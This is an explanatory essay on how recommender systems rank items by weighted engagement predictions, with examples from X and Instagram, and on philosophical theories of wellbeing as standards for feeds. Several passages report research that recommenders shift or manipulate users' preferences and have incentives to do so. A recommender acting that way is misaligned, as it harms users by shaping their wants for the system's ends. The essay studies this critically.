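# Optimising recommender systems for wellbeing on several dimensions

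## How recommenders rank items and what they count as success

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or songs for a particular person. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next track on a streaming service and arrange the front pages of news sites and shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually has no query to answer and relies on records of what this person and others have done before. An early ancestor was Tapestry, which researchers at Xerox PARC presented in 1992. Its users recorded their reactions to documents so that other people could use those reactions to filter documents. Paul Resnick and Hal Varian introduced the name "recommender systems" in 1997. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) argues that the name has made the technology sound better than it is, since a recommendation suggests trusted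 advice and these systems also steer attention and shape preferences.

Recommenders on large platforms compute a score for each item, called the ranking objective, and put the highest-scoring items at the top. Most platforms build this score mainly from predictions of what each person will do. The score by itself does not measure whether people are better off for doing those things.

### From a pool of items to a feed

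*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial recommenders share. During moderation, people and classifiers remove items that break the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, candidate generation (or retrieval) narrows the remaining items, of which there may be billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. This stage has to be fast, and engineers tune it to include too many items rather than too few. Ranking then scores each candidate. Finally, re-ranking compares the best candidates with one another, because variety depends on the list as a whole.

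Real systems depart slightly from this order. X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 release, traces one request through it. The system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It keeps the extra 15 because X applies its visibility rules after ranking, and those rules remove some posts. X also adjusts the scores so that one prolific author cannot fill the feed. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 per cent, and the share continues to fall to a minimum of 25 per cent. A last step weighs the posts' scores against how similar the posts are to each other.

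Generative recommenders, which produce a list of items much as a language model produces words, could in principle replace the whole sequence of stages, but most serve as the retrieval stage, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Even OneRec, which pioneered end-to-end generation, works best when it proposes 512 candidates and a second model picks among them. In a live test, this arrangement raised time spent in the app by 0.54 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for OneRec's own top choices.

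### The scoring formula

The usual score is a weighted sum:

score(i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(response k to item i)

Here i is a candidate item and k runs over the possible responses, such as a click, a comment or a share. P is the estimated probability that this person will respond that way if shown the item, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that response. The platform X describes its final score in the same way. Deployed formulas add many terms and corrections to this core.

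The predictions come from machine-learning models trained on logs of past behaviour. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Instagram's owner, Meta, describes one large model that makes many of Instagram's predictions at once. Much of each prediction comes from the viewer's habits. The predicted chance that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so a high prediction may reflect the viewer more than the post.

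The platform sets the weights itself. Instagram's engineers tune theirs by online Bayesian optimisation, in which they try some settings on live users, fit a statistical model to the results and use that model to choose the next settings. They optimise for a handful of company-level measures. Because the formula is configured rather than learned by a model, the engineers can add or remove a term within hours.

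The weights matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10, and either of two posts could go at the top of someone's feed.

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 0.8 |
| A friend's news | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5 |

The political post ranks first, although the person is more likely to click on the friend's news. With a comment weight of 2.5 the two posts would tie, and with a lower weight the friend's news would rank first. Even if all four probabilities were exactly right, the order would still depend on the weight chosen for comments.

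X's published weights include 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, with −59 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post, according to Social Media Today. As JOPR points out, these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions, so readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score about as much as a 5 per cent chance of a like raises it. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score, so the ratio between two weights is a poor guide to how much the company values one action over another.

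The weights also change over time. An older published set gave a reply 13.5 and a like 0.5, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses that set to model how posts spread. Mick, an analyst who keeps a running commentary on the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, records five successive values for "not interested" since August 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72.

Something like the two-post example seems to have happened on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what people say they value with what the feed shows them. In autumn 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire on 19 personal values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Posts from accounts they followed tended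 to fit their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the finding broadly, as people engaging more with what they disagree with. Epstein gave 404 Media a narrower account, in which the mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that the weight on replies caused the pattern. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that a 15-fold boost to predicted replies on friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. By JOPR's reading of the code, the boost is fourfold, because X adds 15 to a base weight of 5 when two people follow each other.

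### What counts as success

Engagement here means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, comments, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues add that platforms choose behaviours "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". Any other input to ranking, such as a survey answer or a rating of an item's quality, is a non-engagement signal.

The claim that platforms maximise engagement can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms and separates four levels of objective. The highest level is company goals, such as revenue or the number of people who use the app each day. The second is team goals over six to twelve months, which a company measures against a group of users who did not receive the new features. The third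 is the results that decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two. The lowest is the terms in the ranking formula. A company that doesn't care about clicks themselves may still give them a large weight in the formula if they help to bring people back.

A frequent higher-level goal is retention, meaning that users come back. Meta judged five of the six Instagram ranking terms that Chen and colleagues tested primarily by sessions, or separate visits to the app. Chen and colleagues regard sessions as the best available stand-in for daily users and the hardest measure to inflate by reordering posts. The gains in sessions are tiny. Rewarding posts that a viewer seemed likely to share outside Instagram raised such shares by 59 per cent and sessions by 0.088 per cent, compared with a formula that ignored outside sharing. Meta does not always put time spent first, and it launched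 another term, which predicts whether a viewer will ask for more posts like a recommended one, even though this reduced time on the feed by 0.118 per cent. Pinterest uses similar measures. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports on "successful sessions", time spent and actions such as saving an image, and justifies the first by its correlation with weekly use.

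According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed method for finding the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments are slow and can test only a few combinations of weights, and in ordinary usage data it is hard to separate the effect of a weight from differences between users. Ranking by predicted engagement does hold attention, though. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months.

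### Preferences, proxies and Goodhart's law

The case for treating engagement as a sign of benefit rests on the economic concept of revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what someone chooses. For example, a person who opens one video and skips another has shown which they prefer. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked. If choices accurately reflected what people want, a platform that predicted behaviour well would be giving people what they want.

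Users' behaviour often doesn't match their preferences. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and finds that the ranking amplified emotionally charged, hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents. Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour can misrepresent preference, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. Clickbait is a familiar case of missing information, because readers choose an article by its headline before they can judge the article itself.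 *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) notes that disappointed readers may stop trusting the recommendations. Jannach also gives an example that involves no deception, in which a system recommends the new Star Wars film to a Star Wars fan. The prediction is almost perfect, but the recommendation is almost useless because the fan already knew about the film.

So engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Every proxy has some error. If older people read more slowly, for example, time on a page will overstate how satisfied they are. A worse problem, known as Goodhart's law, is that a proxy tends to fail once someone optimises it. The standard example is a school test that measures learning tolerably well until careers depend on the results and teachers begin to teach to it.

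In a feed this can happen in at least two ways, one of which needs no change in anybody's behaviour. Suppose most posts that attract comments are worth reading and a few attract comments because they enrage people. A post drawn at random from those with comments will probably be fine. But a ranker takes the very top of a list of thousands, and the enraging posts may be concentrated there. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with this. It found that users rated a smaller share of posts with very high reach "good for the world" than average, and a larger share "bad for the world", especially among the top one or two per cent. This is a correlation, and other features of widely seen posts could contribute to it.

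Once replies increase a post's reach, authors also start writing posts to attract them, so a reply indicates less than it used to. In November 2026 X added labels for such posts. According to the labels' description, predicted replies to these posts no longer count towards the score. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

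### Asking people, and what asking leaves out

An obvious remedy is to ask users directly. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate videos. Only a small fraction of users see these surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and can include the prediction in the ranking score like any other term. The predictions are rough, and one platform at the workshop put their typical correlation with real answers at about 0.2.

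A rating of this kind is a non-engagement signal, but it is still a stated preference. It records what someone wants or approves of in one item at one moment. The answer also depends on the wording. Participants in the workshop had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and neither question is about whether the post did the reader any good. Item-by-item questions also miss the effect of the items taken together. Someone might rate each of forty videos as worth the time and still regret spending the evening on them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds by overall balance and diversity, not post by post.

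Wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, may be different again. Stray and colleagues include health, relationships and a sense of purpose in it. They treat it as an open problem for recommenders because designers would have to define it, measure it in a running product and optimise for results that take months or years to appear. Designers would also have to adopt some view of what wellbeing is, which philosophers disagree about. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Objective-list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. The capability approach focuses on a person's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. Mixed theories combine these elements, for instance by requiring that a person enjoy things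 worth enjoying. Preference-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer. Of these theories, it is the one on which a designer could, in principle, work out what to rank first from a good enough record of preferences.

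## Is getting what one prefers the same as faring well?

Recommender research usually treats its task as finding the items that best match a user's preferences. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, connect this approach to welfare economics, which judges how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. The approach depends on choices showing what people prefer, which clickbait gives reason to doubt, and on people faring better when they get what they prefer. Even a platform that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would have to assume the second before it could call a good match a benefit.

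According to preference-satisfaction theory, getting what one prefers is what faring well consists in, not just a common cause of it. The theory is attractive because it allows a good life to differ from person to person, and nobody else decides what is good for them. But its supporters disagree about which preferences count, and a recommender would have to record very different things depending on the answer.

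### Actual, informed and laundered preferences

The simplest version of the preference view counts every preference a person actually has. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejects it in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every fulfilled desire counts, the recovery has made Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe. James Griffin, quoted in Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*, similarly complains that people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many have nothing to do with their own wellbeing.

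Parfit considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life. The boundary is hard to draw because, as Heathwood points out, a devoted fan seems to gain something when the team wins, although the desire is about the team. The Success Theory still covers much more than feelings, so someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when deceived, even if they never find out. The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that people want real love and respect, and would not settle for an illusion that felt the same.

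Suppose a dating app introduces a user to an admirer and they happily exchange messages for a year, but the admirer is a fake account. The user's behaviour and survey answers would both indicate satisfaction. On the Success Theory, the recommendation was still bad for the user, and the app could discover this only by checking facts about the admirer.

Many supporters of the theory count informed preferences instead of actual ones. Harsanyi defines these as the preferences a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for A, so A is in his interest by a standard that is still his own. Griffin also defended an informed-desire account, in which a desire counts when it rests on a proper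 appreciation of its object.

Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a step by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and rational counterpart would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed counterpart would want him to want clear fluids. The extra step is useful because full information can change what a person wants for themselves. Someone who already knew the plot of every thriller might not want to watch one, but could still want their less informed self to watch a good one.

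An informed-preference recommender would rank items by what the person would choose if they understood each item and its effects on them. Logs don't record these hypothetical choices, and Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly. A platform gets a little closer by asking for a rating after a video, when the person knows what was in it, instead of counting the click before it. But the person still doesn't know how a year of similar videos would affect them.

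Laundered versions go further and discard some preferences because of what causes them. Harsanyi excludes what he calls spurious preferences. His examples are compulsions, such as washing one's hands dozens of times a day, and tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. A recommender that followed him might ignore a user's fortieth refresh of a feed in an hour, or a subtitled film that someone keeps adding to a watchlist because it seems sophisticated but never opens. So laundering can discount what people say they want as well as what they do.

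It is difficult to find the genuine preferences beneath people's errors. Economists call the attempt preference purification. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022), critics object that it assumes an inner rational agent who has consistent preferences and is kept from acting on them only by bias and weakness. If people have no such agent, removing the errors may leave no definite preference. Beck argues that whether this objection succeeds depends partly on which notion of rationality one has in mind.

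### Wants that seem to be poor guides

Better information would help someone who falls for clickbait or takes the wrong medicine, but it would not help the man in an example Parfit borrows from John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics and would still rather count grass. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be the better life for him. Parfit thinks it is inadequate to reply that hardly anybody is like this, because anyone who agrees that the man's informed preference could be bad for him has already rejected the theory. Objective-list theory avoids the problem, since on that theory doing mathematics can be better for him whatever he prefers.

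A more common problem is that people adjust their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster named his study of this, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. These adaptive preferences form unintentionally, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by desires or contentment because people in lasting poverty may learn to want little. He cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were a notably deprived group in India at the time.

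Recommenders could reinforce this kind of adaptation. Imagine a cleaner who never opens advertisements for supervisors' jobs because she assumes that nobody would hire her. A job site that learns from her clicks will stop showing them, which gives her even less reason to think she could get one. Telling her about the jobs may not be enough, because she could know about them and still have stopped wanting one. Elster's account suggests a better test. A preference that merely adapted to a lack of options should tend to reverse when the options appear, while one that came from trying the alternatives should not. The site could show her the better jobs for a while and check whether she becomes interested. A lack of interest would still prove little if employers really would turn her down, since her options would be as narrow as before.

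People also have wants that they would rather not have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called spontaneous wants first-order desires, and wants about which desires to have or act on second-order desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wants to stop wanting cigarettes has both. Second-order desires are one kind of meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) treats agreement between the two levels as one part of being authentic, and gives the example of a lawyer who goes to work every day but wishes she had become a painter. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. A person who is trying to give up celebrity gossip and a person who loves it may both pause over the same story, and a ranker that treats the pause as a sign of interest will show both of them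 more gossip.

Parfit shows that we can't ignore every desire a person would prefer not to have, though that rule seems natural. Someone in severe pain intensely wants the pain to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it they would not be suffering. Ignoring the desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for them.

Parfit prefers Global theories, which count only preferences about one's whole life or some part of it taken as a whole, to Summative theories, which add up all the desires a person fulfils and subtract the ones that go unfulfilled. He imagines giving someone an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor harm. Every morning the person wakes with a very strong desire for an injection and can satisfy it at once. The person would prefer not to be addicted, but this preference is weaker than the daily craving. A Summative theory implies that the addiction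 is a benefit, because it creates an endless series of strong desires and fulfils them all. A Global theory gives the more plausible answer, because it counts only the person's preference about whether to live as an addict.

A feed that adds up predicted satisfaction item by item has the same structure as a Summative theory. Take again the person who watches forty videos and regrets the evening. Suppose each video satisfies a small desire worth 1 point, and the unmet desire to spend the evening some other way subtracts 15 points. The sum is 40 − 15 = 25, so a Summative theory counts the evening as a success. A Global theory does not count the forty small desires, because the person took them into account when deciding how to spend the evening.

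Heathwood defends the Summative view against the drug case. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, get it, know that they were getting it and feel no pleasure. And if the injections are pleasant and harmless, they resemble a daily cup of coffee, so it is no longer obvious that the person is worse off. The wish to be rid of the habit might even be irrational, like the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing can feel about innocent pleasures. Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear, since a preference about this morning's injection is also about a part of one's life considered as a whole.

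His reply is somewhat persuasive for feeds. A person's embarrassment about watching cartoons may be no better a guide to what is good for them than their enjoyment of the cartoons. But his comparison with coffee depends on the habit being harmless, and the person may have lost sleep or missed an evening with friends because of the forty videos. Harsanyi offers a more practical test in his discussion of real drug addiction. He would accept that an addict truly prefers to quit if the addict has thought about it carefully and acts accordingly, for example by seeking medical help. Setting a time limit on an app, or deleting it every few weeks, might be similar evidence.

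### When the feed produces the preference

In all these cases the preference exists before the recommender acts, but a recommender can also create preferences. Milano and colleagues criticise the usual formulation of the recommendation problem for paying too little attention to where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context. A recommender that aims for a close match between items and preferences can choose items to fit a person's preferences or shift those preferences towards the items it has, and a score that measures only the match will reward both.

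In an invented example, an app can fill someone's feed with either woodworking or political arguments, and the person's tastes will shift towards whatever they see. The numbers measure how strongly the person would favour each feed.

| Preferences used to judge | Woodworking feed | Politics feed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 3 |
| After months of woodworking | 7 | 3 |
| After months of politics | 2 | 9 |

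Woodworking scores higher by the person's preferences today, 6 to 3. But if the app compares how satisfied the person will be in each future, politics scores higher, 9 to 7. Asking the person later won't settle which feed is better, because they will endorse whichever one they received.

Parfit discusses a smaller case with the same structure. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of his choice either way. If his gladness proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He therefore compares how strong his preferences would be. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home is better. For the feeds in the table, this method favours the politics feed.

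Heathwood describes a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you don't like, with new friends and a career that don't interest you, and you can never go back. A drug will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of what you want. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he would not choose it himself and doesn't think refusing it is irrational. Most people would probably see the case as a reason to doubt the theory.

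An alternative is to judge every future by the preferences a person has now. Harsanyi's own version uses only present preferences, partly to avoid the difficulties that changing desires create. This protects the woodworker, but it also rules out too much. Heathwood imagines someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if they did. Judged by their present preferences, their dull usual meal is better for them. A music service that followed this rule could never count a new taste as a gain, though helping people find new music is a large part of its purpose. A person's present preferences may also be the result of what the service recommended to them in the past.

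Informing people doesn't solve the problem either, since a person could know exactly how the app had changed them and still prefer politics. Laundering preferences might, but only with some account of which changes are acceptable. Designers can't avoid the question by training systems only for short-term results. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, and that even those trained for short-term results can cause systematic, undesirable shifts.

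One response is to ask people how they would like their tastes to change. Someone might want to learn to enjoy jazz but not want to become angrier about politics. Work cited in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) holds that preventing manipulation by recommenders requires knowledge of such meta-preferences. A feed could change these too, so they are an imperfect standard, but months of political videos can't have influenced an answer that someone gave before watching them.

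Economists have a similar problem whenever a policy changes the preferences they would use to judge it. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) examines this problem for large-scale interventions. The problem is harder for a large recommender because it intervenes all the time, so there may be no unaffected period to use as a baseline.

### The charge that recommender research has no theory of welfare

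In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) use problems of this kind to make an argument about the whole field. They begin with researchers' usual account of recommender systems, in which a system estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. They point out that this account is a moral justification as well as a technical description. It implies that recommenders are valuable because they make people better off, with preference satisfaction as the measure of how well off people are.

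This justification needs an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent one. As a result, most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter to welfare. Instead, they find vague appeals to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also give several connected reasons to doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter. They conclude that the usual justification is defective and outline an interdisciplinary research programme to develop a better one.

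The challenges are hard to treat one at a time. Suppose a system predicts that someone will click on a political video, and they do. The click might reflect a misleading title, a habit the person is trying to break, or a taste that earlier recommendations created. In the last case, the system helped make its own prediction come true, so the prediction's accuracy is poor evidence that the system has served the person. Correcting the title would not break the habit, and neither correcting the title nor breaking the habit would address the taste.

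Their argument is strongest against research that reports more accurate predictions and assumes that users benefit. It has less force against a platform that measures wellbeing separately or claims only to entertain. It also leaves open whether some refined preference theory is true. Milano (2025), in *Automated recommendations*, likewise objects that predicting preferences rests on untenable assumptions about what the data mean and implausible ones about what a recommendation is for. Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Priyanjana Bengani, who work on recommenders, saw part of the problem earlier. In an article summarised in a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), they explain that watching people's choices can't reveal what they want or what is best for them.

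Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broader case about artificial intelligence in general. They criticise four assumptions that often go together:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, a numerical measure of preference averaged over possible outcomes.
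- A system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences.
- A system serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

They find the first assumption in recommender research, where many papers presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. Machine-learning researchers often allow for mistakes with a model called Boltzmann rationality:

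P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If two videos have expected utilities of 2 and 1 and β is 1, the person will pick the better video about 73 per cent of the time. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the better one.

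The model treats mistakes as random noise, but real mistakes are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention framing effects, loss aversion and other biases. A misleading thumbnail, for example, deceives nearly everyone in the same way, so a system using this model would overestimate how much people value the video.

The formula also reveals a deeper difficulty. If every utility changes sign and β does too, their product stays the same. The model then describes a person who reliably chooses what is worse for them, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour. Nobody believes this about people in general, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations can't rule it out either. To infer benefit from behaviour, a designer has to assume something about when people go wrong.

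Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, often for a particular context. A list of preferences therefore omits much of what matters to the person. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They still accept learning a numerical reward in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. By this reasoning, a system that picks songs for a run could keep learning from skips, but one that selects news would need standards for selecting it well.

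One might object that the negotiation brings preferences back in, since people will argue for the standards they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a judgement about whether something meets a particular norm from a preference about what should happen all things considered. For example, a reader can judge that an article is accurate and still not want to read it. This answers only part of the objection, because people may also disagree about what a social feed is for, which would make it difficult to agree on its standards. The paper surveys many arguments briefly and does not aim to settle them.

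### What preferences can still contribute

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson's 2009 article "Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics" argues that preferences are evidence of what is good for people but do not constitute it, so one can keep using preferences without accepting preference-satisfaction theory. The evidence is good when people are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and are competent judges. Hausman's book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* defends much of economists' use of preferences, but argues that economists' explanations and predictions also depend on theories of how preferences form.

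This view deals well with the hard cases. The grass-counter's preference is some evidence about his good, but other evidence can outweigh it. A preference that a feed has manufactured is weak evidence, like the testimony of a coached witness. For recommender design, the view suggests trusting choices more in some settings than in others. Someone comparing bicycle pumps probably knows what they need, but someone scrolling at two in the morning may not be trying to benefit themselves at all. To tell where preferences are reliable, a designer then needs some other idea of welfare, or at least some other evidence of it. According to Beck, Hausman has suggested that preference purification could make the evidence from preferences usable in more cases.

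A different defence appeals to autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. Thoma (2020) describes an ideal of anti-paternalist welfare measurement, on which economists should not impose their own idea of what is good for a person. They should override the person's views about what to do only for the sake of others. Some philosophers trace this ideal to the belief that a person's attitudes determine what is good for them. But people can also respect a decision they think is bad for the person making it, as doctors do when a competent patient refuses treatment.

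Respect for users' autonomy is a strong reason for a platform to follow their explicit instructions, such as muting a topic or showing only friends' posts. It is a much weaker reason to rank posts by inferred preferences, since a driver who slows down to look at a crash hasn't asked to see more crashes. A platform also can't respect autonomy by doing nothing, because it has to put the posts in some order. Brown proposes making recommenders controllable and explainable, so that users can act on the desires they endorse and understand why they see what they see. This would make the feed more the user's own, but it would not guarantee that the user fared better, since people can freely make bad choices.

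The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more formal method in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and the conditions under which the person chooses, d. The conditions are features such as the order of the options or the time of day, which affect the choice without changing what is on offer. If C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose, their rule is:

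x ranks above y if, in every situation (X, d) that counts and offers both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower-ranked one when both are available. If the person's choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking. They then allow an analyst to discard choices made in situations where evidence from psychology or neuroscience indicates that the person misunderstood or failed to notice something. In one of their examples, an American in London looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit.

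Suppose someone always picks a documentary over a gossip video from a menu, but keeps watching the gossip video when it starts automatically. If both choices count, the two videos can't be ranked. If experiments showed that people in the automatic condition often hadn't noticed that they could switch, a designer could discard those choices and rank the documentary higher. The designer would need evidence of a mistake, but no theory of what makes a life go well. That is the method's great advantage over laundering by intuition, and the method suits features that exploit inattention. However, the designer can't discard a choice merely because it looks unwise.

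The method is less helpful for the woodworker whom the app has turned into a follower of political arguments. That person may always choose politics attentively and with a full understanding of the options. Those choices all count unless the process that formed the taste makes them suspect. When the evidence does justify discarding choices, the remaining ones may leave many pairs of items unranked.

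*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that if a suggestion about where to go or how to get there may well leave the traveller worse off, the system should let the person choose without a recommendation, or offer something safer. This can be hard to predict, because two people who visit the same places may differ widely in how much they value the activity and how much they mind the journey. A travel app loses little if it makes no suggestion, but a social feed has to put something at the top, so its nearest equivalent might be to use an order the user has chosen or to show fewer posts.

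## Objective lists, capabilities and mixed accounts of wellbeing

The man who counts blades of grass gets what he most wants, but on objective-list theory he still misses out on achievement. Parfit, who gave the theory its name, suggests that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity.

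The woodworker whom an app turned into a follower of political arguments is now very satisfied, so his present preferences can't show that anything went wrong. But Parfit's list counts being manipulated as bad for a person, so if the app manipulated him, that was bad for him on this account, however much he enjoys the result.

A list theorist and a preference theorist could agree about how well every actual life goes, because people who knew all the facts might always want the things on the list. They would still disagree about why those things are good. The preference theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, while the list theorist thinks its being bad for them explains why they don't want it.

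### Listing what is good and explaining why

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, generalises this disagreement into a distinction between enumerative and explanatory theories. An enumerative theory lists what is good for people, while an explanatory theory explains why something is good for someone. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while divine-command theory explains what makes an act wrong. Objective-list theory is enumerative and preference-satisfaction theory is explanatory. Some theories are both. Aristotle's, for example, lists the parts of a good human life and explains them by the function of a human being.

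A preference theorist might claim to have a list with a single entry, "whatever the person wants". Fletcher replies that we learn nothing from this entry until we find out what the person wants. Still, the preference theorist knows how to find out what is good for someone, whereas a designer who starts from a list has to decide what belongs on it. This may be part of the preference theory's appeal to people who build recommenders.

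In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker proposes testing whether a good belongs on the list by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If that life is no better for the person living it, the good does not belong on the list. If it is better, the good may belong, but only once we have ruled out that some other good came with it and made the difference. For example, a designer who wonders whether a large online following is good for people in itself could compare two cooks with equally enjoyable lives, equally good friends and equal skill, only one of whom has 100,000 followers. If the popular cook seems no better off, a following is at most a means to other things.

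The legal philosopher John Finnis, by contrast, thinks that people grasp the basic goods directly, without proof. *Vignettes of insight* explains that a proof would have to appeal to something more basic than the good, in which case the good would not be basic. One can only remind people of everyday experiences, such as wanting to know the answer to a question, that help them see why the good is worth pursuing.

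### Three lists compared

Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) lists seven basic goods. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (Tollefsen, 2020) gives them as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness means using one's own intelligence to decide how to live. Fletcher's list has six items and Hooker's has five. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what a feed could do.

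| Good | Finnis (1980) | Fletcher | Hooker | Could a feed affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Yes, as sociability | Yes | Yes | Partly, by showing friends' news or by using up time for friends |
| Achievement | No | Yes | Yes, if significant | Indirectly, by teaching skills or by using up time for practice |
| Knowledge | Yes | No | Yes, if important | Yes, by choosing what people learn about |
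| Pleasure | No | Yes, and happiness too | Yes, if innocent | Yes, within seconds |
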